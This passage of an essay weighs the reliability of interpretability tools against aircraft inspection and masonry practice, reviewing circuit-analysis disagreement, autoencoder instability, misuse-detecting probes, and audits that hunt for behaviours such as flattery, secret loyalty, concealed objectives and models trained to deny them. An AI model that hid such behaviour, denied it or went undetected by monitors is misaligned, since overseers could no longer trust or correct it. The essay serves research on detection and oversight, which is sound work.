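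Full-size checks are the weakest of the three. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, then among the largest models in use. When the team substituted the autoencoder's reconstructions for the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This full-size result is discouraging, but it again concerns reconstruction. Anthropic's audits of its released models show that the tools can find things in large systems, but the audits don't compare the tools' performance with a prediction from small systems. Durand and Lesley found their 6 to 10 per cent by making that kind of comparison.

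Results from the two models in *AxBench* suggest that such comparisons would produce surprises. From the smaller model to the larger, the average steering score for prompting rose from about 0.71 to 1.07, while the score for SAE features stayed near 0.17. The gap measured on the smaller model would therefore have badly underestimated the gap on the larger one, which was still far smaller than the models people most want to inspect.

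Starting a useful set of charts for one tool wouldn't be hard. Probes are the obvious choice, since their basic design is settled and they take little compute to train. Three sizes of model, two layers, two amounts of training data, two kinds of text and two ways of combining the scores for individual words would make 48 combinations, the same number as Durand's first set. Some of these five variables would probably not matter, and something nobody had varied might matter a great deal, as the bending of the blades did. But an engineer with the 70-billion-parameter model would at least have a starting point and a prediction to compare with the result.

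## Do two analysts of the same model reach the same finding?

Designers can rely on a propeller chart only if a second laboratory testing the same propeller would measure nearly the same efficiencies. Likewise, nobody could enforce a rule that a circuit's necessity must be at least 0.7 if one analyst measured 0.8 and another measured 0.4 in the same model.

Two analysts can agree on a finding and both be wrong, because they can share a mistake. But if their findings contradict each other, someone who has seen only one finding has no reason to trust it.

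*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and others in 2023 and Stander and others in 2024, that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. In 2025 Wu and others showed that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. An auditor who has a week to examine a model can't wait for another paper to reconcile conflicting findings.

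### One task analysed 15,840 ways

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much a finding depends on the analyst's settings. Mahale tested GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model, on indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary", the person who receives the flowers.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 12 blocks of neurons. Mahale counts 32,491 connections among these parts and the model's input and output. A discovery algorithm scores each connection's importance, and the analyst keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. The analyst chooses seven settings in the process. Mahale took every option for these settings from published work and registered the plan before the main run.

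| Setting | What the analyst chooses | Options | Flip rate if everyone chooses the same option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to score the circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation | What to put in place of the parts that are switched off | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | The quantity used to judge each connection's importance | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | How good the circuit's score must be, which determines its size | 3 | 70.7% |
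| Corruption | How to alter the prompts used for comparison | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | Which version of the prompts to use | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | Which prompts to sample | 5 | 73.1% |

Only five of the seven kinds of ablation use altered prompts, so ablation and corruption together give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 options. The total is 22 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 combinations. Mahale planned a seventh discovery objective, but it crashed on the software's own standard version of the task.

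In 8,279 combinations, no circuit met the threshold. For each of the other 7,561, a fixed program wrote a short claim stating whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The claims were modelled on the documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems.

The most common claim, made in 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour comes from a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, made in 28.5 per cent, was that it comes from a sparse circuit in the late layers. A developer who wanted to change the behaviour would start in the early or the late layers depending on which of these claims they had read.

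### The flip rate

The flip rate is the probability that two analyses, picked at random, give different claims. If N is the number of analyses and n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers that gave each claim, then:

F = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] ÷ [N(N − 1)]

Suppose ten analyses split 4, 3 and 3 among three claims. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analyses, 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 24 agree, so the flip rate, the share of pairs that disagree, is 1 − 24/90 = 0.73. Mahale found almost the same rate, 73.2 per cent. Nine claims appeared in that study, and an even split among them would have given a rate of about 89 per cent.

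Mahale had decided in advance that any flip rate clearly above 20 per cent would count as unstable. Ten analyses that split 9 to 1 have a flip rate of exactly 20 per cent.

Mahale also proposes a test for accepting a claim. The analyst lists every defensible combination of settings, with a published source for each option, and runs them all. A claim is acceptable if at least 95, 90 or 80 per cent of the results agree on it, depending on how much disagreement the regulator will tolerate. The regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. Mahale's 41.1 per cent is below all three thresholds, and so is the 72.9 per cent for the vaguest version of the claim, which had only two possible values.

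An analyst who wants to meet the criterion could leave out settings that give awkward answers, so someone else would have to check the list of settings.

### Would standard settings fix it?

Standardising the evaluation metric helped most, but the flip rate was still 59.4 per cent. Standardising any other single setting left it at 70 per cent or more.

Circuit size mattered more than any of the seven settings. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit's size is part of what an analyst claims about the model. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5 per cent, against 42.3 per cent for random sets of connections of the same sizes. The discovered circuits' greater stability is evidence that they contain some information about the model.

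Without this control, the comparison reversed and random circuits appeared more stable. A random set of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 heads and blocks, so it always produces the same claim. Analysts can therefore agree perfectly on a claim that contains no information about the model.

Large discovered circuits had the same problem. About a third of them had at least 5,000 connections, and these all produced one claim, which lowers the 27.5 per cent figure. At each size up to 2,000 connections, the flip rate was between 34 and 58 per cent.

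Mahale tested one small model on one task, so the figure for a modern model could be higher or lower. Mahale planned to repeat the test on a second small model, Pythia-160M, but had not done so when the paper came out. The threshold also removed analyses unevenly, and just over half of those that remained used the same evaluation metric.

No human analysts took part either. The 73.2 per cent figure weights every combination equally, whereas real analysts would probably mostly use a few default settings and agree more often. Adding methods that supported the most common claim would reduce the rate, so Mahale can't conclude that the figure is a lower bound just because the software lacks some defensible methods.

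### Scores that depend on the test

Analysts can also disagree about how good a single circuit is. Kevin Wang and others published the best-known circuit for indirect object identification in 2023, and reported that it alone recovered 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in slightly different ways. The typical score rose well above 100 per cent when they switched off individual connections instead of whole components. The score fell when they switched parts off at every position in the text, not just at those the circuit left out.

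Even the order of the arithmetic changed the score. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins before dividing gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5 = 100 per cent. Working out a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75 + 200) ÷ 2 = 137.5 per cent. The second method also gave much higher scores on the real circuit.

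Makou, Niu and colleagues later found a bigger effect in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which tested a set of connections in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Accuracy was 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection from the components involved than when they kept only the selected connections.

Some of these differences arise because the tests measure different things. If an analyst replaces activations with zeros, the circuit has to include whatever information indicates that a name should come next. If the analyst replaces them with averages over similar prompts, that information is preserved, and the circuit only has to select the right name.

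Miller and colleagues showed how much this matters using tiny networks built from known programs, so the correct circuit was known in advance. Three discovery algorithms all found the correct circuit when the answer key used the same ablation as they did. They had seemed to make mistakes because the original key was based on replacing activations with zeros, while the algorithms replaced them with activations from other prompts. Some of Mahale's 73.2 per cent may therefore come from analysts correctly answering different questions, but probably not much, since standardising the ablation barely reduced the flip rate.

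### The same settings with different data

Analysts who use all the same settings may still disagree if they use different examples. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from an existing one, with repeats allowed, and used each to look for a circuit. They measured overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of ten connections each that share five have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56.

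Two analysts can reach different findings partly because a connection's importance depends on the prompt. In GPT-2 small, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size, even when researchers calculated the effect exactly. The faster approximations that most analysts use varied more.

Changing the settings while keeping the data fixed could produce even less overlap. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, some circuits had an overlap of only 0.07 to 0.09 with the most typical one. Those circuits had only about ten connections, so substituting a few changes the overlap a lot.

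Méloux and colleagues suggest that a circuit should have an average overlap of at least 0.8 across 100 or more resampled datasets to count as stable. Barez and colleagues include stability among their five dimensions, but this suggestion gives it a numerical threshold. The threshold is tentative but testable, like Soule's 40 seconds.

### Features that change with the random seed

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Their training starts from random numbers determined by a seed. If the model has one true set of features, the choice of seed shouldn't affect the result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed.

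Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one dictionary with its best counterpart in another and measured how closely the two directions matched. In the toy model, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, where 1 means identical. They counted a feature as shared if it scored at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder and had the same counterpart in each. By this standard, two dictionaries for a small Pythia model shared 42 per cent of their features, and two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent.

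Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no real counterpart in the second dictionary. An auditor who trained only the second dictionary would have missed that feature.

Sparse autoencoders can perform similarly and still learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run, but only 2 per cent of features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent matched.

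Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run, though most features appeared in nearly every run or almost none. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and compared only the decoder directions.

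Removing the unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every run, but each run divided that region up differently. When the researchers built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often, it was more stable and reconstructed activations about as well.

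An auditor can therefore reduce the problem by training several autoencoders and pooling the results. But unstable features are active less than half as often as stable ones, so an auditor who keeps only the stable features may discard one that indicates a rare fault.

### When several explanations fit perfectly

More data and better algorithms can reduce disagreement caused by noise, but they can't help if several explanations pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

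The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. It could also check whether "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first" is true. Both methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ.

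Eighty-five circuits in the network reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations of what its neurons computed, which makes 45,543 explanations in all. Starting instead with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that matched their steps produced 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Many of these explanations contradict one another.

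They then trained many more small networks. None had exactly one valid circuit interpretation, and larger networks had more interpretations. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, so real models, which do many tasks, may be less ambiguous than these small ones, though nobody can check a language model this thoroughly.

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. An engineer could likewise use either of two circuits if both predict how the model will behave and what an intervention will do. Having two circuits becomes a problem when they imply different interventions, or when a regulator asks which one describes the model.

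### Are the different circuits doing the same thing?

The best counterargument to this evidence is that the analysts may be describing the same computation in different ways. If a model has several routes to the same answer, a discovery algorithm that removes connections one at a time may keep one route on one run and a different route on the next.

Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections found for a given band appeared in all three runs.

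The circuits nevertheless did much the same job. A circuit from one run worked about as well on another run's examples as on its own. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. When the researchers moved activations between a prompt with rare words and one with common words, in either direction, the model nearly always gave the answer for the prompt the activations came from. They also trained small models to use two different mechanisms, and their method detected the difference.

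Mahale tested whether the GPT-2 circuits are interchangeable by checking whether they got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, but some of that agreement is due to chance. If two unrelated circuits each get 70 prompts out of 100 right, they should both be right on about 49 and both wrong on about 9, and so agree on 58. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning complete agreement. The circuits scored 0.015, so Mahale concluded that they are not interchangeable.

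That conclusion is too strong. The random seed determined which prompts each analysis used, and Mahale doesn't explain how the comparison matched prompts between analyses with different seeds. If it compared different prompts, kappa would move towards zero whatever the circuits were doing. The smallest circuits also picked the right name only about half the time, so they hardly explain the behaviour. Mahale also used a family of fast approximate algorithms that Makou and colleagues had avoided. In most of their models, one of these algorithms found circuits that recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, against 79 to 99 per cent for circuits of the same size from a slower method.

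The same correction for chance weakens one of Makou and colleagues' results. Their circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts, but the circuits were right 88 to 96 per cent of the time, so unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would have agreed about as often. Their argument therefore depends on the tests of transplanted activations and shared connections, and Mahale ran no equivalent of either.

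Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed the method. The reply therefore has good support when analysts use the same careful method on different examples, but little when they choose their own settings. It also doesn't support claims about where a behaviour is located, which a developer needs to know before editing the model.

Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. This addresses variation between runs but not the variation that comes from analysts choosing different settings. None of these studies measured how often real analysts disagree, which would require giving several teams the same model and question, letting them choose their own methods, and comparing their reports.

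## How often does a tool find a fault that is really there?

Two inspectors can agree that a wing is sound when it is cracked. To find out how often inspectors are right, someone has to give them parts whose cracks can be checked independently and count how many of the cracks they find. The US Air Force did this on a large scale in the 1970s, after a fatal crash.

### The F-111

In December 1969 an F-111, a fighter-bomber with movable wings, lost its left wing during low-level bombing practice, and both crew members died. The steel fitting on which the wing pivoted had broken at an inch-long surface crack, according to *Nondestructive Evaluation Technology Initiatives Program II (NTIP II)* (Forney, 2006), a history of the Air Force's research on inspection. The crack dated from manufacture, and inspectors had missed it repeatedly.

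The Air Force first responded with a test that didn't depend on anyone seeing a crack. Engineers cooled each F-111 to minus 40 degrees and loaded its wings to 7.33 times the force of level flight, so that a dangerously cracked part would break on the ground. They repeated the test at intervals for the next 25 years, and 11 aircraft failed it.

From the mid-1970s, the Air Force also required designers to assume that critical parts already contained flaws of a specified size. They could assume smaller flaws only if experiments had shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that inspectors would find 90 per cent of them.

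The largest crack that inspectors might miss also determines how often an aircraft needs inspection. Berens and Hovey (1981), in *Evaluation of NDE Reliability Characterization*, explain that engineers take the longest crack that could have escaped the last inspection, work out how long it would take to grow to a critical size, and schedule the next inspection at half that time. If the crack would become critical after 4,000 flying hours, the next inspection is due after 2,000. If engineers overestimate how well inspectors can detect small cracks, they will set the interval too long.

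### Probability of detection

Inspectors may find one crack and miss another of the same length. AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks*, part of an online handbook for aircraft designers, attributes this to the inspector's ability and attitude, the shape and material of the part, the working conditions, and the crack's position and orientation. Engineers therefore describe an inspection by its probability of detection, the proportion of all cracks of a given size that representative inspectors would find in a defined setting.

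Plotting this probability against crack length gives a rising curve. Berens and Hovey used three such curves to represent typical inspections. With a for the length in millimetres and p for the probability of detection, one of them is:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −0.65 + 0.88 ln a

| Length of crack | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 2 mm | 49% |
| 5 mm | 68% |
| 10 mm | 80% |
| 25.4 mm | 90% |
| 59.4 mm | 95% |

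On this curve, inspectors find about half of 2-millimetre cracks but still miss one in twenty 6-centimetre cracks. AFGROW's *NDI Methods Summary* points out that detection is not certain at any practical crack size.

### Have Cracks, Will Travel

The data behind the curve came from a two-year field study known as "Have Cracks, Will Travel". Lockheed-Georgia staff took pieces of aircraft structure with fatigue cracks to 5 Air Force depots and 15 air bases, where the usual inspectors examined them with their usual equipment. After the inspections, the team found and measured the cracks in every piece. Berens and Hovey count about 22,000 inspections of 174 cracks, with as many as 107 inspectors examining the same crack.

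The results, which the Air Force published in 1978, were poor. Forney reports that the smallest flaws inspectors could find even half the time were generally up to ten times too large. A later study of engine parts found a smaller shortfall, mainly because inspectors worked in more controlled conditions. The methods for such studies eventually went into a military handbook, now *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009).

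The study measured people and equipment together. A laboratory test of an ultrasonic probe can show that a crack produces a signal, but not whether an inspector at an air base will notice the signal.

### Why 29 out of 29?

Inspectors whose true probability of detection is only 90 per cent could still find every crack in a trial by luck. The probability of this is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of cracks, which gives 0.9²⁸ = 0.052 for 28 cracks and 0.9²⁹ = 0.047 for 29. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence will accept at most a 5 per cent chance that a perfect result was luck, so the inspectors must find at least 29 out of 29, as 28 out of 28 falls just short. NASA also uses 29 as the minimum number of flawed specimens for this kind of demonstration.

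By the same reasoning, three finds in three trials show only that the probability of detection is at least 37 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. If the inspectors miss one fault, they need 45 finds in 46 trials to show a probability of at least 90 per cent with the same confidence.

The 90 per cent target was chosen partly for convenience, because a higher target would have needed far more specimens. Nobody is particularly interested in a crack that inspectors miss one time in ten, as AFGROW observes, but demonstrating 99 per cent with the same confidence takes 299 finds in 299 trials.

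Berens and Hovey also simulated engineers repeating a whole study. On the curve in the table, inspectors reach 90 per cent at 25.4 millimetres. A study should usually give a longer figure because it allows for 95 per cent confidence, but half of the simulated studies gave more than 71 millimetres and a tenth gave more than 380. The errors were mostly on the safe side, but an engineer with only one study couldn't tell how large its error was. Berens and Hovey concluded that such single figures were of limited practical use.

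Figures can also stay in use after the evidence for them has been lost. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* traces the standard flaw sizes from the Space Shuttle programme. Some came from a statistical analysis in 1973, but others rested on undocumented engineering judgement or uncited data.

### One hidden objective, four teams

Interpretability researchers can run similar trials by planting faults in a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic ran one, which they called an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to give the kinds of answers that tend to be overrated by reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth, which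 could only converse with the model, did not.

Three successes out of three are encouraging, but they show only that the detection rate is at least 37 per cent. That rate is the share of such teams that would find this particular fault, since all the teams examined the same one. There is just one trial for estimating the share of hidden objectives such teams would find, and one success in one trial shows only that the share is at least 5 per cent.

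The game also can't show how much interpretability contributed and how much the training data did, because the successful teams had both. They used sparse autoencoders, searched the data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour.

### Fifty-six altered models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

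The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 sample conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

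The inspector was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with a model and use one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
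| Getting the model to write the user's next message, with many prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't read the model's activations. Their advantage came mainly from the second model, which wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the answers. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

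Interpretability tools helped mostly on the easier models. The success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to an average of 46.9 per cent with the five interpretability tools on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little for any group. The two most useful tools were another form of steering and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. Each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but a tool that made no difference would do so on about 7 by chance.

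Some of the interpretability tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes hardly used a tool, couldn't tell its useful output from noise, or saw the right evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. They had tuned the tools by checking whether the output contained clues to the behaviour. This is like checking in a laboratory that a crack produces a signal, which the Air Force had learned from its field study was not enough.

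### Reading the results as an inspection engineer would

The 58.0 per cent figure in *AuditBench* comes from 896 investigations, 16 on each of 56 models, but these cover only 14 behaviours, just as the Air Force's 22,000 inspections covered only 174 cracks. Some behaviours are much easier to find than others. With chat alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. If success rates typically differ between behaviours by about 30 percentage points, the margin of error for behaviours in general is about 17 points, rather than the 3 or so that 896 independent investigations would give.

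The number of behaviours also limits what the test can show. An auditor who found all 14 would have demonstrated, with about 95 per cent confidence, a detection rate of at least 81 per cent for behaviours of this kind, since 0.81¹⁴ is about 0.05. To demonstrate 90 per cent, the test would need at least 29 different behaviours, and more copies of the existing 14 wouldn't count towards that number.

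Averages across different groups can mislead as well. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* gives an example in which analysts pooled inspections of four different engine disks and got a curve that didn't describe any of them. Text completion with many prompts succeeded in 58.0 per cent of investigations overall, but a developer who expected that rate would be wrong about both kinds of model. It succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of investigations in the two groups of models that had learned from documents, so the rate for models that had learned from conversations must have been about 31 per cent.

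An engineer would want a curve of detection rates instead of an average, but a curve needs a measure of the flaw, such as crack length, on its horizontal axis. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* requires that this measure be unambiguous and that flaws with the same measurement produce similar signals. It therefore excludes shapeless damage such as corrosion unless someone can find a suitable measure.

Hidden behaviours may not have an obvious size, as cracks do, but how often a behaviour appears could serve as one. Sheshadri and colleagues measured this by giving each model 50 situations designed to bring the behaviour out. They also note that the agent reliably found behaviours such as flattery by chatting with the model, because those appear in ordinary answers. Plotting detection rate against frequency would show whether interpretability tools have an advantage on behaviours that rarely appear, where it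 would matter most.

The largest omission in *AuditBench* is a measure of false calls, in which an inspector reports a fault that isn't there. An inspection that flags everything never misses a crack, but *MIL-HDBK-1823A* notes that it is useless. The handbook recommends testing three uncracked places for every cracked one, or at least one, and says inspectors must not know which places are cracked, or whether any are. In *AuditBench*, all 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent is told to find one and gets ten guesses. The results don't show what the agent would report about a model with no planted behaviour, so a developer who receives ten suspicions about a new model doesn't know how seriously to take them.

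By the handbook's standard, a test with 29 faulty models would ideally include 87 unaltered ones. These don't all have to be separate models, because inspectors can use independent sound areas of a cracked specimen. An auditor could similarly check one altered model for several unrelated behaviours, only one of which was planted.

The handbook also recommends testing at least three of each thing that matters, such as inspectors or instruments, and warns that three may still be too few. *AuditBench* used only one kind of inspector, a small model from 2025. A more capable agent might make better use of the interpretability tools, so the rates may already be out of date.

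### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Researchers who plant a fault know what a tool should find, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. The difference between the two training methods in *AuditBench* shows how much a fault's origin can matter. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and others, who found that simple interpretability techniques could recover the subject of the training documents from some models. A tool that does this has detected traces of how the researchers planted the fault, and it might find nothing in a model that picked up the same behaviour gradually from millions of unrelated examples.

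The planted behaviours are also unusually distinct. Each model received brief extra training on a single theme and showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did. At first, many readily confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they trained the models not to confess.

Planted faults could also be harder to find than natural ones in some ways. Nobody deliberately trains an ordinary model to deny a particular habit, and developers who watch a model throughout its training may notice a natural fault as it develops.

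Aircraft engineers have the same difficulty with artificial cracks. AFGROW warns that the character of the cracks significantly affects inspection results. Engineers therefore use different specimens for different purposes. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* suggests cutting artificial notches into real production parts to check that an inspection covers the whole part. To measure detection, it calls for specimens that resemble the real parts in shape, finish and heat treatment. For some inspections, its preferred specimens are engine parts that cracked in service.

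The nearest equivalent to a part that cracked in service is a model that turned out to have a fault after its release, such as excessive flattery. Researchers could give such a model to auditors who hadn't heard about the problem. Few models will be suitable, and an AI auditor's training data may describe the fault. But even a few would show whether detection rates for planted faults are roughly right for real ones.

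### Probes that monitor use

Developers also inspect individual conversations while people use a model. A probe for harmful requests is easier to test than an audit for hidden objectives, because researchers can collect thousands of example requests.

Google DeepMind uses probes of this kind on Gemini, its main family of models. The probes need little extra compute because they use activations that the model computes anyway. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read the whole text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) says this efficiency is central to proposals for low-compute protection against misuse, and cites one from 2025 by Cunningham, Peng and others. It also cites studies in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text.

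Researchers usually summarise a probe's accuracy with the score from 0.5 to 1.0 used in earlier sections, which comes from a curve of hits against false alarms. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* criticises such curves for ignoring how common the fault is and how large it is.

When misuse is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves misuse, and a probe catches 90 per cent of misuse with false alarms on 1 per cent of innocent conversations. In a million conversations, 100 involve misuse and the probe catches 90 of them, but it also flags 9,999 innocent ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real. The probe would be a poor basis for blocking conversations, but it would work well as a first filter. A slower, more accurate classifier would then need to read only about 1 per cent of the traffic, although it would not see the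 10 cases that the probe missed.

The detection rate depends on who decided what counts as misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that watch a model for assistance with cyberattacks. Its labels come from a language model acting as judge, and passages the judge left unlabelled are left out of both training and evaluation. If those passages are the difficult ones, the measured rate will be too high. For example, a probe might catch 95 of the 100 passages the judge labelled harmful, but only 8 of another 20 harmful passages the judge left unlabelled. Its measured rate would be 95 per cent, but its true rate would be 103 ÷ 120, or about 86 per cent. The Air Force avoided this problem by finding and measuring the cracks in its specimens after the inspections.

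These probes follow a fixed policy for one model, and we don't yet know whether the results carry over to other deployed systems. Extending the probes to detect help with biological weapons would require new training data and a separate evaluation. A developer therefore can't assume that the rate for one kind of misuse applies to misuse in general.

### Audits of released models

Anthropic has also used internal readings to examine its models before release, and has published some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the audits described earlier, these readings showed that a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and revealed misaligned behaviour that ordinary tests had missed. Anthropic could use this information to judge the models, which readers might not expect from the *AuditBench* averages.

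Audits don't provide a detection rate when nobody knows how many faults the model had. An audit that finds three problems may have found all of them or a small fraction. More generally, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the crucial failures that external testing handles poorly.

Developers could estimate part of the rate by planting faults in some copies of a new model and giving the audit team both the altered and unaltered copies. The team wouldn't know which was which, and would have the same tools and time as in a real audit.

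For now, researchers can calculate a rate with an error bar for some planted behaviours and for kinds of misuse with enough labelled examples. Even then, the rate can fall short of the aircraft standard. The agent found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. If the attempts count as independent, its success rate is at least 86 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and it used only chat, without any interpretability tool. No comparable figure exists for hidden faults that arise in ordinary training, which are the ones auditors most want to find.

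## When can a rule of thumb be trusted?

Few teams have the resources to run the trials needed to measure a detection rate. For everyday choices, such as which layer to read or which tool to try first, interpretability researchers mostly rely on rules of thumb, which usually work but haven't been derived from theory. Builders relied on such rules for centuries. Some worked at almost any size, while others failed as soon as someone applied them beyond familiar sizes.

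### The mason's rope

A stone arch pushes outwards as well as down, so it needs a buttress thick enough to resist the push. *Reclaiming Engineering in the Minds of the Public* (Hammack, 2021) describes how a medieval head mason, who had probably never learned to read or calculate a ratio, found the right thickness. He laid a rope along the curve of the arch from one wall to the other, cut it to length, folded it into thirds and chalked the folds. He then put the rope back and copied the chalk marks onto the arch. Next, he stretched a rope in a straight line from one mark to the nearer foot of the arch, and continued the line beyond the foot by the same length. The buttress was as thick as the horizontal distance this extension covered.

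For a semicircular arch, the method makes the buttress exactly a quarter as thick as the span. For a common pointed shape, in which each side is an arc centred on the opposite foot, the fraction is about 0.23. The buttress is slightly thinner because a pointed arch pushes outwards less. Other builders used other fractions. *Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006) cites a late Gothic manuscript that sets the buttress at three tenths of the span, and Renaissance rules for heavier vaults that set it at between a third and a half.

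In 1638 Galileo argued that rules of this kind must fail for large structures. If a building doubles in every dimension, its weight grows eightfold, but the cross-sections that carry it grow only fourfold, so the stress doubles. Many historians accepted the argument and then had to explain how builders using a mistaken method had put up cathedrals.

Huerta answers that stone buildings rarely come near to crushing. The main piers of St Peter's in Rome carry an average of 1.7 newtons per square millimetre, and even a medium sandstone can withstand about 20. An arch collapses when the line of force through its stones reaches the edge of the masonry in enough places for the arch to fold, as if on hinges. Doubling every dimension makes all the forces eight times as large but doesn't change their directions, so the line stays in the same place relative to the stone. A shape that is stable at one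 size is therefore stable at any size, unless the stress becomes high enough to crush the stone.

The masons also left a margin. A semicircular arch thinner than about an eighteenth of its span can't stand, and a safe one is typically two or three times that thick. For an 18-metre span, the minimum is about 1 metre, so a safe thickness is 2 or 3 metres. Huerta calculates that a designer who considered only the strength of the stone would add just 80 millimetres to the minimum and leave the arch on the verge of collapse.

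With that sandstone and a safety factor of 2, stress becomes the limit at a span of about 128 metres. The longest medieval span that Huerta mentions, a bridge at Trezzo in Italy, was 72 metres. Masons could use the rule safely without knowing its limit because their spans stayed well below it.

### The Dee Bridge

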